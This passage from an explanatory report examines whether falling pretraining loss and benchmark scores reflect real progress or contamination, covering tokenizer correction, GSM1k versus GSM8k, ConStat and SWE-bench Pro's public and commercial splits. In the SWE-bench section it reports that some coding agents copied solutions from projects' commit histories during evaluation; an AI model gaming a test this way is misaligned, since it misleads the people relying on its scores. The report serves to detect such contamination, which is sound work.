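A larger share of code in the training data is an obvious possible explanation for the fall in loss. Raschka mentions it as a typical source of gains in pretraining, and the philosopher Toby Ord has criticised OpenAI's chart, arguing that recent models train with more focus on code. Whether this counts as overlap depends on what the loss should represent, as with the child who practises word problems.

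Public code can come to resemble private code without any leak. Suppose that OpenAI's programmers wrote the held-out files in 2025, using the current versions of several public libraries. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, could not have been trained on code that used those versions. A base model trained in 2026 could have been trained on thousands of public programs that use them, and its loss on the private files would be lower partly for that reason. Sorting the files by when they were written would help test for this effect. If the newer model's advantage is about as large on files from 2021 as on files from 2025, its more recent training data is not the main reason for it.

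Loss could also fall because earlier OpenAI models helped write some of the held-out code and newer models trained on similar machine-written code, which would make them good at predicting its patterns. Comparing the fall in loss on files that people wrote by hand with the fall on files that a model drafted would reveal this, provided OpenAI had kept a record of which were which.

The new pretraining run that gw describes makes these explanations harder to separate. A company that starts a new run after two years is likely to change the model's size, the training method and the data together. One would expect a bend in February or March 2026 whichever of the three mattered most.

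### Correcting for the tokenizer

Log-loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens produced by the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, are. If one tokenizer treats "print" as a single token and another splits it into "pr" and "int", the second adds a prediction that is easy because little else could follow "pr" at that point. The average loss falls even though the model is no better at predicting the code.

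The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, namely the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

bits per byte = (tokens/bytes) × L/ln 2

L is the log-loss per token. Dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from nats to bits, and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte gives bits per byte of text.

Suppose a million bytes of code make 250,000 tokens with an old tokenizer and 300,000 with a new one. A model with the old tokenizer and a log-loss of 0.91 per token needs 0.25 × 0.91/0.693 = 0.33 bits per byte. A model with the new tokenizer and a log-loss of 0.76 per token also needs 0.30 × 0.76/0.693 = 0.33 bits per byte. A new tokenizer that splits the code into 20% more tokens would therefore account for the whole fall from GPT-4's level, with no improvement in prediction.

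OpenAI changed its tokenizer from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the models after GPT-4 probably look worse than they are, because the newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, and a larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict. This might conceal some progress during the plateau. The switch also came about two years too early to cause the bend in 2026. The tokenizer could explain the steep part only if OpenAI had switched again, this time to shorter tokens.

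Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but not for differences in context length or for overlap with the training data. A model predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text, so the loss falls if testers show the newer model a whole file and the older one only the last few pages. Testers should use the same length for both, or report the gain from the longer window separately. A passage that the model has memorised will have a low loss in bits per byte with any tokenizer.

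### A small set of files

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small. Ord worries that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

How much a small sample matters depends on whether one cares about the level of the loss or the change in it. Suppose the set has 50 files, and that a model's average loss varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the overall average is then

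0.3/√50 ≈ 0.042

so with a different 50 files, a model at 0.76 could easily have come out at 0.70 or 0.82. But every model in the series faces the same files, and a file that is hard for one is usually hard for the next. If the improvement from one model to another varies between files with a standard deviation of only 0.1, its standard error is 0.1/√50, or about 0.014. A fall of 0.15 is more than ten times as large as that, so chance would be a poor explanation. A fall of 0.022 is only about one and a half times as large. With these invented but plausible figures, the steep descent is secure and the slow early slope is not, which is another reason not to rely on the ratio of seven.

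Counting tokens overstates the sample size. Those 50 files might contain 200,000 tokens, but tokens in the same file share an author, a purpose and often whole phrases, so treating them as 200,000 separate results makes the margin of error far too small. Resampling whole files instead of single tokens avoids this.

A small set is also easier to fit by accident. If a laboratory uses the same files for years to choose between training mixtures, it will tend to keep the mixtures that happen to suit those files, just as a company that tests 27 versions of a model tends to keep a lucky one. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI describes the set as its "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that its researchers use it regularly. Testing on newly written files from the same codebase would show whether the gain carries over, but it would not rule out the influence of similar public code.

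### How much overlap would it take?

A simple calculation gives some idea of the scale. Suppose that a share s of the tokens in the held-out code has a close match in the newer training text, so that the newer model predicts those tokens with an average loss of 0.05. Suppose also that it does no better than GPT-4 on the rest, with a loss of 0.91. Its average loss is

L = 0.05s + 0.91(1 − s)

and for this to equal 0.76,

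s = (0.91 − 0.76)/(0.91 − 0.05) = 0.15/0.86 ≈ 0.17

About 17% of the tokens would have to appear in the later model's training data for overlap to explain its entire advantage over GPT-4. That is a lot for unpublished code, though it is more plausible if the set is small and includes a few files that programmers adapted from open-source projects.

A smaller share could still explain part of the fall.

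| Overlapping tokens | Average loss if the rest stay at 0.91 | Loss on the rest if the average is 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 17.4% | 0.76 | 0.91 |

With 5% overlap, the newer model would have improved from 0.91 to 0.80 on code it had not seen, a real gain of 0.11, or about three quarters of the apparent gain. With 10% overlap, the real gain would be about half the apparent one. The same calculation can be applied to METR's two slopes. The later rate exceeds the earlier one by 0.134 a year, so overlap alone could account for the acceleration only if nearly 16% of the tokens started overlapping each year.

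These results depend on how predictable the overlapping tokens were beforehand. In general the contribution of overlap is

fall = s × (loss before − loss after)

where both losses refer to the overlapping tokens only. An open-source licence at the top of a file contributes almost nothing, because GPT-4 could already recite it. If its tokens went from 0.10 to 0.05, even a codebase consisting of nothing but licences would show a fall of only 0.05. Rare names and long numerical constants are a different matter. If such tokens went from 3.0 to 0.05, then 5% of them would be enough to take the average all the way from 0.91 to 0.76.

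Overlap may also lower the loss slightly on many tokens. If the newer model was trained on a lot of code in a similar style, but on none of the same lines, it might predict three quarters of the tokens slightly better, with a loss of 0.71 instead of 0.91. The average loss would again fall by 0.15.

OpenAI could distinguish copying from familiarity with a style by checking where in the files the loss fell. Copied passages should appear as long runs of tokens that the older model predicted poorly and the newer one predicts almost perfectly. Familiarity with a style and better modelling both produce many small improvements throughout the files, so this check would not separate those two.

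### Comparing several kinds of text

Separating them requires testing the models on other text as well. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object to the common practice of reporting perplexity on a single undivided collection of held-out text. Such a collection contains many domains, or kinds of text with their own vocabulary and conventions, and a model may fit one much better than another. They built a benchmark to examine these differences rather than assume that a result in one domain extends to the others.

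Suppose a laboratory measures the loss of an old and a new model on its private code, public code, newspaper articles and physics papers, all written after both models' training cutoffs. If loss falls only on the private code, the laboratory should look for a leak. If it falls on both kinds of code but not on the articles and papers, the new model has probably had more or better training on code. If it falls by a similar proportion on all four, the natural explanation is that the new model is better at predicting text in general, since a leak of the laboratory's private code could not improve the prediction of physics papers.

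The date of the public text matters a lot. If the text is older, a model may have been trained on the articles used to test it, which could make loss fall faster on public text than on private text. A faster fall on old public code would therefore be weak evidence about whether the private code was free of overlap, because both could have some. A faster fall on the private code would be more worrying.

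In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov made this kind of comparison using models whose weights anyone can download. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Each mixture contained three datasets, all newer than any of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Ivanov adjusted the losses so that they did not depend on the tokenizer.

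Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly across models. Correlations between single datasets were sometimes weaker, so a series that rests on one codebase calls for caution. Ivanov concludes that Ord's objection about the focus on code doesn't matter much. This is reassuring, but a strong correlation is expected anyway among models that differ more than a hundredfold in size. A model with a trillion parameters will usually beat one with 8 billion on code, web pages and everything else, and these large differences can hide a smaller one between newer and older models. A sharper test would be to compare models with equal loss on web text and check whether the newer ones have lower loss on code. The sample also includes none of OpenAI's closed models, whose training mixtures may have changed more, or less, than those of the open models.

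Ivanov mainly wanted to estimate how much capability improves when loss does not. A formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date explains 90% of the variation in scores across the 19 models. At a fixed loss, scores rise by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improve by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress seems to come from something the base model's loss doesn't capture. Changing the mixture of text hardly affected the result.

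Ivanov attributes the rise in capability score (ECI) at a fixed loss to advances outside pretraining, mainly in later training. Overlap could also explain some of the rise, because ECI depends on benchmarks and more practice on benchmark-like tasks during later training would raise scores at the same loss. An analysis that compares loss with ECI needs to check both for overlap, since the loss can be free of it even when the capability score is not.

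### When the training data change as well

A similar fall in loss across many kinds of text is good evidence against a leak of one private file or codebase, but much weaker evidence against a change in the training data that affects all the texts in the same way.

Suppose the laboratory adds more recent code, news and science to its new model's training text and removes badly written pages. The four test texts are also recent and mostly well written, so loss falls on all of them. Or suppose that people increasingly use language models to write, so newspaper articles, physics papers and programs all contain more of the same predictable phrasing. The new model was trained on more machine-assisted writing than the old one, so it predicts all four texts better. In both cases, a single change in the data makes the private and public curves fall together.

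Private code from 2019 contains little machine-written text, and recent models won't have been trained on it as long as nobody has published it since. Public text from 2019 has only the first of these advantages, because any recent model may have been trained on it. If loss on the old private files falls as fast as on new ones, neither recent topics nor machine-written phrasing can explain much of the improvement. The old files could still resemble public code from the same year, which might explain some of it.

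A more direct approach is to vary the training data and the model separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this using published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they chose a representative recipe for building and training a model and a new data collection. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, far fewer than are used to train commercial models.

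They did not compare the results by loss on a fixed text because they thought it obvious that models trained on different data can't be compared that way. A fixed text favours the training collection that most resembles it. If one collection is 10% code and another is 40%, the second will tend to give lower loss on code and the first may give lower loss on prose, but neither result shows which collection makes the better model. The same objection applies to OpenAI's series unless the training data stayed much the same from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is very unlikely.

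Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They found that better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, so a model could reach the same score with about a twelfth of the computation, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data mattered nearly as much at OpenAI, better data was the largest source of progress there, and it is also the one that makes a fall in loss on fixed text hardest to interpret.

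Using benchmarks instead of loss avoids one difficulty but adds noise, as Patel and Han acknowledge. To reduce it, they trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. The newer training collections might also contain more questions in the style of the ten benchmarks, or even some of the questions themselves, so part of the twelvefold gain could come from practice on the task. It might work better to measure both loss on several old and new private texts and scores on questions that no training collection could contain.

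### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's post by publishing his company's pretraining loss over time. Loss falls in both companies' charts, which makes it less likely that the decline at OpenAI is merely a quirk of its codebase. However, both companies may have moved towards more code, or better data, during the same years.

The loss levels of the two curves are not comparable, because Anthropic cannot have tested its models on OpenAI's private files and some code is easier to predict. The same model would have a lower loss on a repository full of automatically generated settings than on one full of original algorithms. Mowshowitz adds that tokenizers, training methods and datasets all affect the score, and suggests that at first the trend within one family of models matters more than a comparison between families. Pachocki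 proposes that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This would require loss levels that are comparable between developers.

A fair comparison would require both companies to test their base models on the same unpublished text, with the same amount of preceding context, and to report bits per byte. An outside organisation could supply the text through an enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot, so that neither company would see it. The ranking could still depend on the kind of text chosen. Computer code would give an advantage to the company that had trained on more code, while legal contracts might reverse the order.

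## Comparing matched public and private questions

Researchers can test the same model on public questions, which may be in its training data, and on a matched private set of unpublished questions with the same form and difficulty. A model that relies on having seen the public questions should do worse on the private ones. This method avoids the difficulty of comparing companies that measure loss on different text.

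To build such a set, test makers work out the public test's specification, such as its topics, question length and number of solution steps, and write new questions to fit it. They then check that the two sets are equally hard. Finally they run each model on both, with the same prompt and scoring rule, and subtract:

public–private gap = public score − private score

If the public and private questions are equally hard, a model with no training-data overlap should score about the same on both. But if the private questions are harder, every model will score lower on them, whatever was in its training data.

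Recht and colleagues used this method in 2019 to look for overfitting in image classifiers by building new versions of the public ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Zhang and colleagues cite that study as a major inspiration for GSM1k, which applied the method to language models.

### How Scale AI matched GSM1k to GSM8k

OpenAI published GSM8k in 2021, with 1,319 test questions that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Scale AI estimated how many steps each question takes by counting the calculations marked in its worked solution. It then asked annotators to write new problems with the same mix of step counts, and showed them GSM8k examples chosen to match. It told them not to paraphrase the examples or reuse a setting. One new question asks at what price Lee must sell 6 shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24.

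The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI discarded it if the two answers differed. This left 1,419 problems, which a quality audit reduced to 1,375. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8k, which can make a problem harder for a language model, so Scale AI removed another 170 to make the two sets' answers similar in size. The final 1,205 problems cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 each, including the checks.

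Nineteen annotators were shown groups of four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem, and they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the GSM1k problems may be slightly easier. But with only 14 people, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 problems, so the timed test could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty.

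Scale AI also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are too old to include GSM8k, and found almost no gap between their public and private scores. This is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, because the largest version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of the public questions and 0.7% of the private ones, and scores that low would hardly differ even if one set were much harder.

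### Which models dropped

Zhang and colleagues report results for 63 models, which they tested in 2024. The gaps in this selection use unrounded scores.

| Model | GSM8k (public) | GSM1k (private) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, built on Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
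| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the private questions at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less consistently. A pattern across a whole family is better evidence than one model's gap, because chance would make some models do worse on the private questions and others do better.

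If memorised questions cause the gap, the models with the largest gaps should also assign unusually high probability to the public questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by calculating the average log probability per character that each model gave to the GSM8k test questions. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36 (p = 0.03), which is in the expected direction, but one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

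Some of the exceptions suggest other causes. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest gap but gave the public questions a rather low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a reward model that grades solutions step by step, and this may have taught Math-Shepherd the reasoning for GSM8k problems without the problems themselves. Developers can also produce a gap by choosing the version of a model that does best on GSM8k, even if no version was trained on the test questions. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, although they gave the test a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

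### Why the strongest models had little gap

Careful filtering of the training data could explain why the best models have small gaps. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve the problems anyway, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions by reasoning, and has memorised the answers to a share m of the public questions it can't solve. Then

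gap = m(1 − a)

If a model has memorised 20% of the public questions it couldn't otherwise solve (m = 20%), the gap between its public and private scores is 10 points if it can solve half the questions, but only 1.4 points if it can solve 93%. Math-Shepherd's observed gap would correspond to m = 7.2/24.6, or about 29%. GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so its m could be as high as 2.2/7.1, or about 31%. GPT-4o may therefore have memorised as large a share of the questions it couldn't solve as Math-Shepherd had, without the test revealing it. The small gap does show that memorisation added little to GPT-4o's score, provided the two sets are equally hard.

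### The margin of error of a gap

Both scores come from a limited number of questions, so the gap contains chance variation from both. Its standard error is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ is the score on n₁ public questions and p₂ is the score on n₂ private ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 public questions and 84% on 250 private ones. The gap is 6 points, and

SE = √(0.9 × 0.1/1000 + 0.84 × 0.16/250) ≈ 0.025

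or 2.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole gap.

It could still come from harder private questions. Suppose models known to be clean, for instance because they are older than the public test, have an average gap of 3 points on the same two sets. Difficulty then explains half of the 6 points. The rest is a comparison of gaps:

excess gap = gap of the tested model − average gap of the clean models

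Even if the clean models' 3 points were exact, the remaining 3 would have a standard error of about 2.5, which puts them within the noise. If the clean models' figure came from a single model with similar scores and independent errors, the standard error would be about 3.5. But the errors are partly shared, because all the models take the same questions. If the private questions happen to be hard, every model's private score falls, and subtracting the clean models' gap removes much of that effect. Testers can take advantage of these shared errors by comparing the models question by question rather than only by their totals.

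More public questions would hardly help, since most of the error comes from the 250 private ones. The testers would need about 1,000 private questions for an excess gap of 3 points to be twice its standard error, again treating the clean models' gap as exact. The extra 750 questions would cost over $110,000 at GSM1k's cost per question.

GSM1k is large enough to distinguish many of its gaps from chance. Under the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models had a positive gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, when chance alone would produce one or two. (The p-values published with the scores are labeled two-tailed but are for a one-sided test.) But the results depend on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with worked examples from outside GSM8k and a different answer format, 12 models exceeded the same threshold. Only five exceeded it both times: Math-Shepherd, Yi-6B-Chat, Command,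 Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B.

The largest change was in DeepSeek's deepseek-math-7b-rl. With the standard prompt, it scored 18.7% on the public questions and 21.7% on the private ones, a gap of −3.1 points. With the other prompt, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, a gap of 6.4 points. The scoring program apparently could not read most of the model's answers to the standard prompt, so memorization could do little to raise that score. Zhang and colleagues found a similar general pattern across model families with both prompts, so the evidence about families is more reliable than a conclusion about any one model.

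### ConStat's reference models

Models that solve nearly all or nearly none of the questions usually lose fewer points on harder questions than models in the middle. Subtracting one average gap ignores this difference because it assumes that every model loses the same number of points. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) replaces the single average with a curve.

They run a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison test, and sort each list of scores separately. They then pair the scores by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. For any score on the comparison test, the curve gives the score that a typical model would get on the original. The estimated inflation is

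δ = score on the original − H(score on the comparison test)

In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the comparison test. Based on the curve, its expected score on the original test is 37%, because the original is much harder for models at that level. The model actually scores 72% there, so δ is 35 points. Subtracting one test score from the other would give a gap of only 12 points. To see whether chance could explain δ, they repeatedly resample both the questions and the reference models, since a different choice of models would produce a different curve.

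The comparison test can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill. If a model's advantage disappears when the questions are reworded, it has memorised the wording. If the advantage remains after rewording but disappears on new questions, the model has learned those particular problems. An advantage that disappears only on another benchmark is the mildest case, and may reflect differences between the benchmarks. The new questions come closest to a matched private set, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and nobody checked their difficulty as thoroughly as Scale AI checked that of its own questions, which the curve is meant to make up for.

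Dekoninck and colleagues call all such inflation of benchmark scores contamination, whatever caused it. Their term therefore covers inflation from choosing a model version by its benchmark score, but not a copied test item that didn't raise the score.

To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained small models on benchmark questions in various ways and obtained 61 usable test cases. ConStat detected 98% of the models whose advantage did not carry over to new questions, while the best rival method detected 71%. These models had trained directly on the test, so the detection rate may be lower when a huge pretraining collection contains only a few copies of the questions. Among widely used models, they found highly inflated scores for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi-34B, as well as for the top three models on a public leaderboard. The GSM1k results agree for the Mistral and Yi families,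 but they show a gap of only about 1 point for Llama 3 70B. The two studies used different questions, and ConStat also covered three other benchmarks.

A good curve depends on reference models whose training data has little overlap with the benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models, including some from the Phi and Mistral families, which had some of the most consistent gaps on GSM1k. Overlap in the reference models raises the curve and makes the test less likely to flag any model. If every developer has trained on the same benchmark to the same extent, all the models will lie on the curve and δ will be zero. ConStat therefore measures how much more a model's score is inflated than the reference models' scores are.

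### SWE-bench Pro's three parts

Matching is much harder for programming tasks, which depend on the software project they come from. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro gives an agent a project's code and a description of a change, then runs tests to check whether the agent made the change without breaking anything else. The benchmark has three parts with different degrees of secrecy (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*).

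| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Nothing |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | The tasks, but not the code |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | The tasks and the code |

The open-source projects have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this requirement to discourage companies from training on the code, but crawlers can still download it.

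The held-out part of SWE-Bench Pro is the natural set to compare with the public part, because Scale AI built it to mirror the public part and keeps it to check for overfitting. However, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official results page, says that held-out results will not be published on the public leaderboards. Even a published comparison would miss some contamination, because both parts take their tasks from the history of public projects, and a model may have seen the original programmers' solutions to either. A gap between the two scores would mainly reveal training on the published benchmark.

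That leaves the comparison between the public and commercial parts. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, recorded Scale's scores for both in September 2026. Four models ran under the same harness, the software that connects a model to the code:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 7.0 |
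| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 7.1 |

The margins in the last column combine the published margins of the two scores. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra had no entry on either board.

Older entries on the two boards are easy to misread. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public board and 9.1% on the commercial one, an apparent gap of over 33 points. But the public run allowed 250 turns, while Deng and colleagues limited the commercial tasks to 50. With 50 turns and a $2 spending limit, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public part, so the fairer estimate of the gap is 8.5 points.

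### Harder projects or contamination?

The commercial tasks may be harder. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to the difficulty of navigating company codebases, while Scale Labs presents it as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of generalisation, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

Differences between projects also make the gap much less certain than the margins in the table suggest. On some public projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. Suppose a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 11 public and 18 commercial projects, the standard error of the gap from the choice of projects alone is

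√(15²/11 + 15²/18) ≈ 5.7 points

so a gap of 10 points could easily arise with no contamination at all. The projects are the sample here, as whole files are for loss on private code.

Comparing gaps between models removes some of this uncertainty, because every model was tested on the same projects. GPT-5.4's gap is 10.9 points larger than Claude Opus 4.6's, with a margin of error of about 10 points if their errors are independent. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 benefited more from overlap with the public part, because these are the largest and smallest of four gaps, and the difference between extremes can be large by chance. The two models may also differ in how well they handle company code.

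A clean reference model would help, but clean models are old and usually weak. GPT-4o came out more than a year before the benchmark, so its original training data can't have included the published tasks, although it might have included the projects' code. It solved 4.9% of the public tasks and 3.6% of the commercial ones. That gap is 1.3 points, compared with 15.7 for GPT-5.4, but both models lost about 27% of their public score. The right comparison depends on how difficulty affects models of different strengths, which ConStat's curve estimates. Drawing that curve would require clean models that score around 50–60% on the public part, and the leaderboard has none from before the benchmark's release.

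Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding contamination in SWE-bench Verified. It then audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by experienced engineers found 34.1%. Some tests required details missing from the task description and so rejected correct solutions, which lowers the public score. Others accepted incomplete solutions, which raises it. Since the audit did not cover the commercial part, it does not show whether the faults make the gap too large or too small. Morph reports that Scale released a validated public set of 642 tasks in September 2026.

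Overly strict tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original solution. If a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, that model can pass where an equally able one fails. Agents can also gain an advantage during the evaluation by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, as The Decoder reports some did.

Separate evidence suggests that some of the public scores involve memorisation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-bench Pro results. Ganhotra wants developers to publish a second score whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest. A second score would be useful here, but the gap between the two scores would also depend on whether the cleaner part was equally hard.

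### A closer match for programming tasks

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 new tasks that engineers wrote for existing projects. Of these, 24 are public and 76 are private. The two parts should be easier to compare because they were produced by the same process and none of the solutions had appeared in public. The paper reports only combined scores, so the public and private results can't be compared yet.

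They also found that the choice of tasks matters far more than chance variation between runs. Repeating the test on the same 100 tasks gave 95% margins of 0.4 to 1.9 points, but allowing for a different selection of tasks gave margins of 3.3 to 5.5. For Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model at 67.3%, this implies that scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of about 24 points. The margin of error on a gap between 24 public and 76 secret tasks would be

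1.96 × 24 × √(1/24 + 1/76) ≈ 11 points

Only a large advantage on the public tasks would stand out.

Comparing a model's gap between public and secret tasks with the gaps of earlier models could make the test more sensitive. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models in early October 2026, before they described the benchmark in November. If the 24 tasks were still unpublished during those runs, the seven models can serve as clean references for later ones. They are also strong models, unlike the clean references for SWE-bench Pro. If, for example, later models gain 15 points on the public tasks and 5 on the secret ones, an existing difference in difficulty can't easily explain the larger public gain.

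### When both scores rise together

Contamination leaves no gap if it raises scores equally on both sets, as could happen with the textbook problems and the teachers' reworded versions. If training on the GSM8k test questions raised a model's score from 70% to 80% on both GSM8k and GSM1k, the gap would stay at zero. Closely copying a public test's form makes its difficulty easier to match, but also makes such a shared gain more likely.

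Easier private questions can also hide contamination. If GSM1k is 2 points easier than GSM8k, a model that gains 2 points from memorised public questions will have a gap of zero. There is weak evidence that GSM1k is easier, both from the timed test with human annotators and from the negative gaps of several Claude and Gemini models. Correcting for a 2-point difference would raise Phi-2's advantage on the public questions from about 6 points to about 8. But using the Claude and Gemini models to make this correction assumes that they are uncontaminated, which is part of what the comparison was meant to determine.

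A leak of the private questions would raise the private score and shrink the gap between the public and private scores. Scale AI had to send GSM1k to model providers to test their closed models, so it kept back a small number of finished questions that are not in the final set. If a later model did much better on GSM1k's 1,205 questions than on the ones kept back, a leak would be the likely reason. Such a small set can only detect a leak that raises scores a lot. For example, with 50 questions and a true score of 90%, the margin of error would be about 8 points.

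Scale AI also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different lineages reached 95% accuracy on it. Once GSM1k is public, it is unsuitable as a private set for any model trained afterwards.

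## Using newly written and altered questions

A test maker who has no matched private set, or whose set is now public, can still test a model on questions it has not seen. They can compare the model's scores on questions written before and after its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. They can also alter old questions so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Demand for such questions will probably grow, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark contamination worsened sharply that autumn and has reached base models.

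### Plotting scores by date

Comparing questions by publication date works best with a source that has published similar questions for many years, such as a programming contest. Testers run the model on all of them and plot its accuracy by the month each question appeared. If the model relies on memorised solutions, its accuracy should fall abruptly at its training cutoff.

Early evidence came from Codeforces, a programming contest website. In March 2023 Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with 8,116 Codeforces problems, of which 1,378 were newer than GPT-4's cutoff of September 2021. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. Each one-unit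 rise in the logarithm of that count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program passed a test case among the older problems, but with no change in the odds among the newer ones (95% interval −1.4% to +1.4%).

The GitHub count makes this much better evidence than a fall in accuracy alone. Newer problems might be harder, but that would not explain why the models did better on problems with more copies on GitHub only when those problems predated the cutoff. The pattern was starker on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by programming, where neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any of the 70 or so newer puzzles.

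### What can go wrong with the dates

The comparison assumes that testers know the training cutoff. Developers publish approximate dates, and OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. A wrong date can hide a break in scores or put it in the wrong place.

The old and new questions also have to be equally difficult. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares models' proofs for olympiad problems from before and after the models' cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems. All the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the results for some other olympiads were mixed or reversed. Contamination can't explain why a model would do better on problems it has not seen, so differences in difficulty probably affected the results.

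When a contest has human entrants, their scores can be used to correct for differences in difficulty between years. Balunovic and colleagues did this when comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than expected from the human results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

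Each AIME edition has only 30 problems. For a model that scores around 85%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two years is about 18 points, so a 10-point excess means little by itself. Excesses across many models are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models were tested on the same 60 problems. QwQ's 40-point excess is stronger evidence, and so is the contrast with HMMT.

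The questions must also differ in substance from existing ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though these were mostly easy and hardly affected the results. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a regularly updated benchmark that measures how well models compress new text, likewise warns that recently published test material can still overlap with training data.

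### A jump at the cutoff

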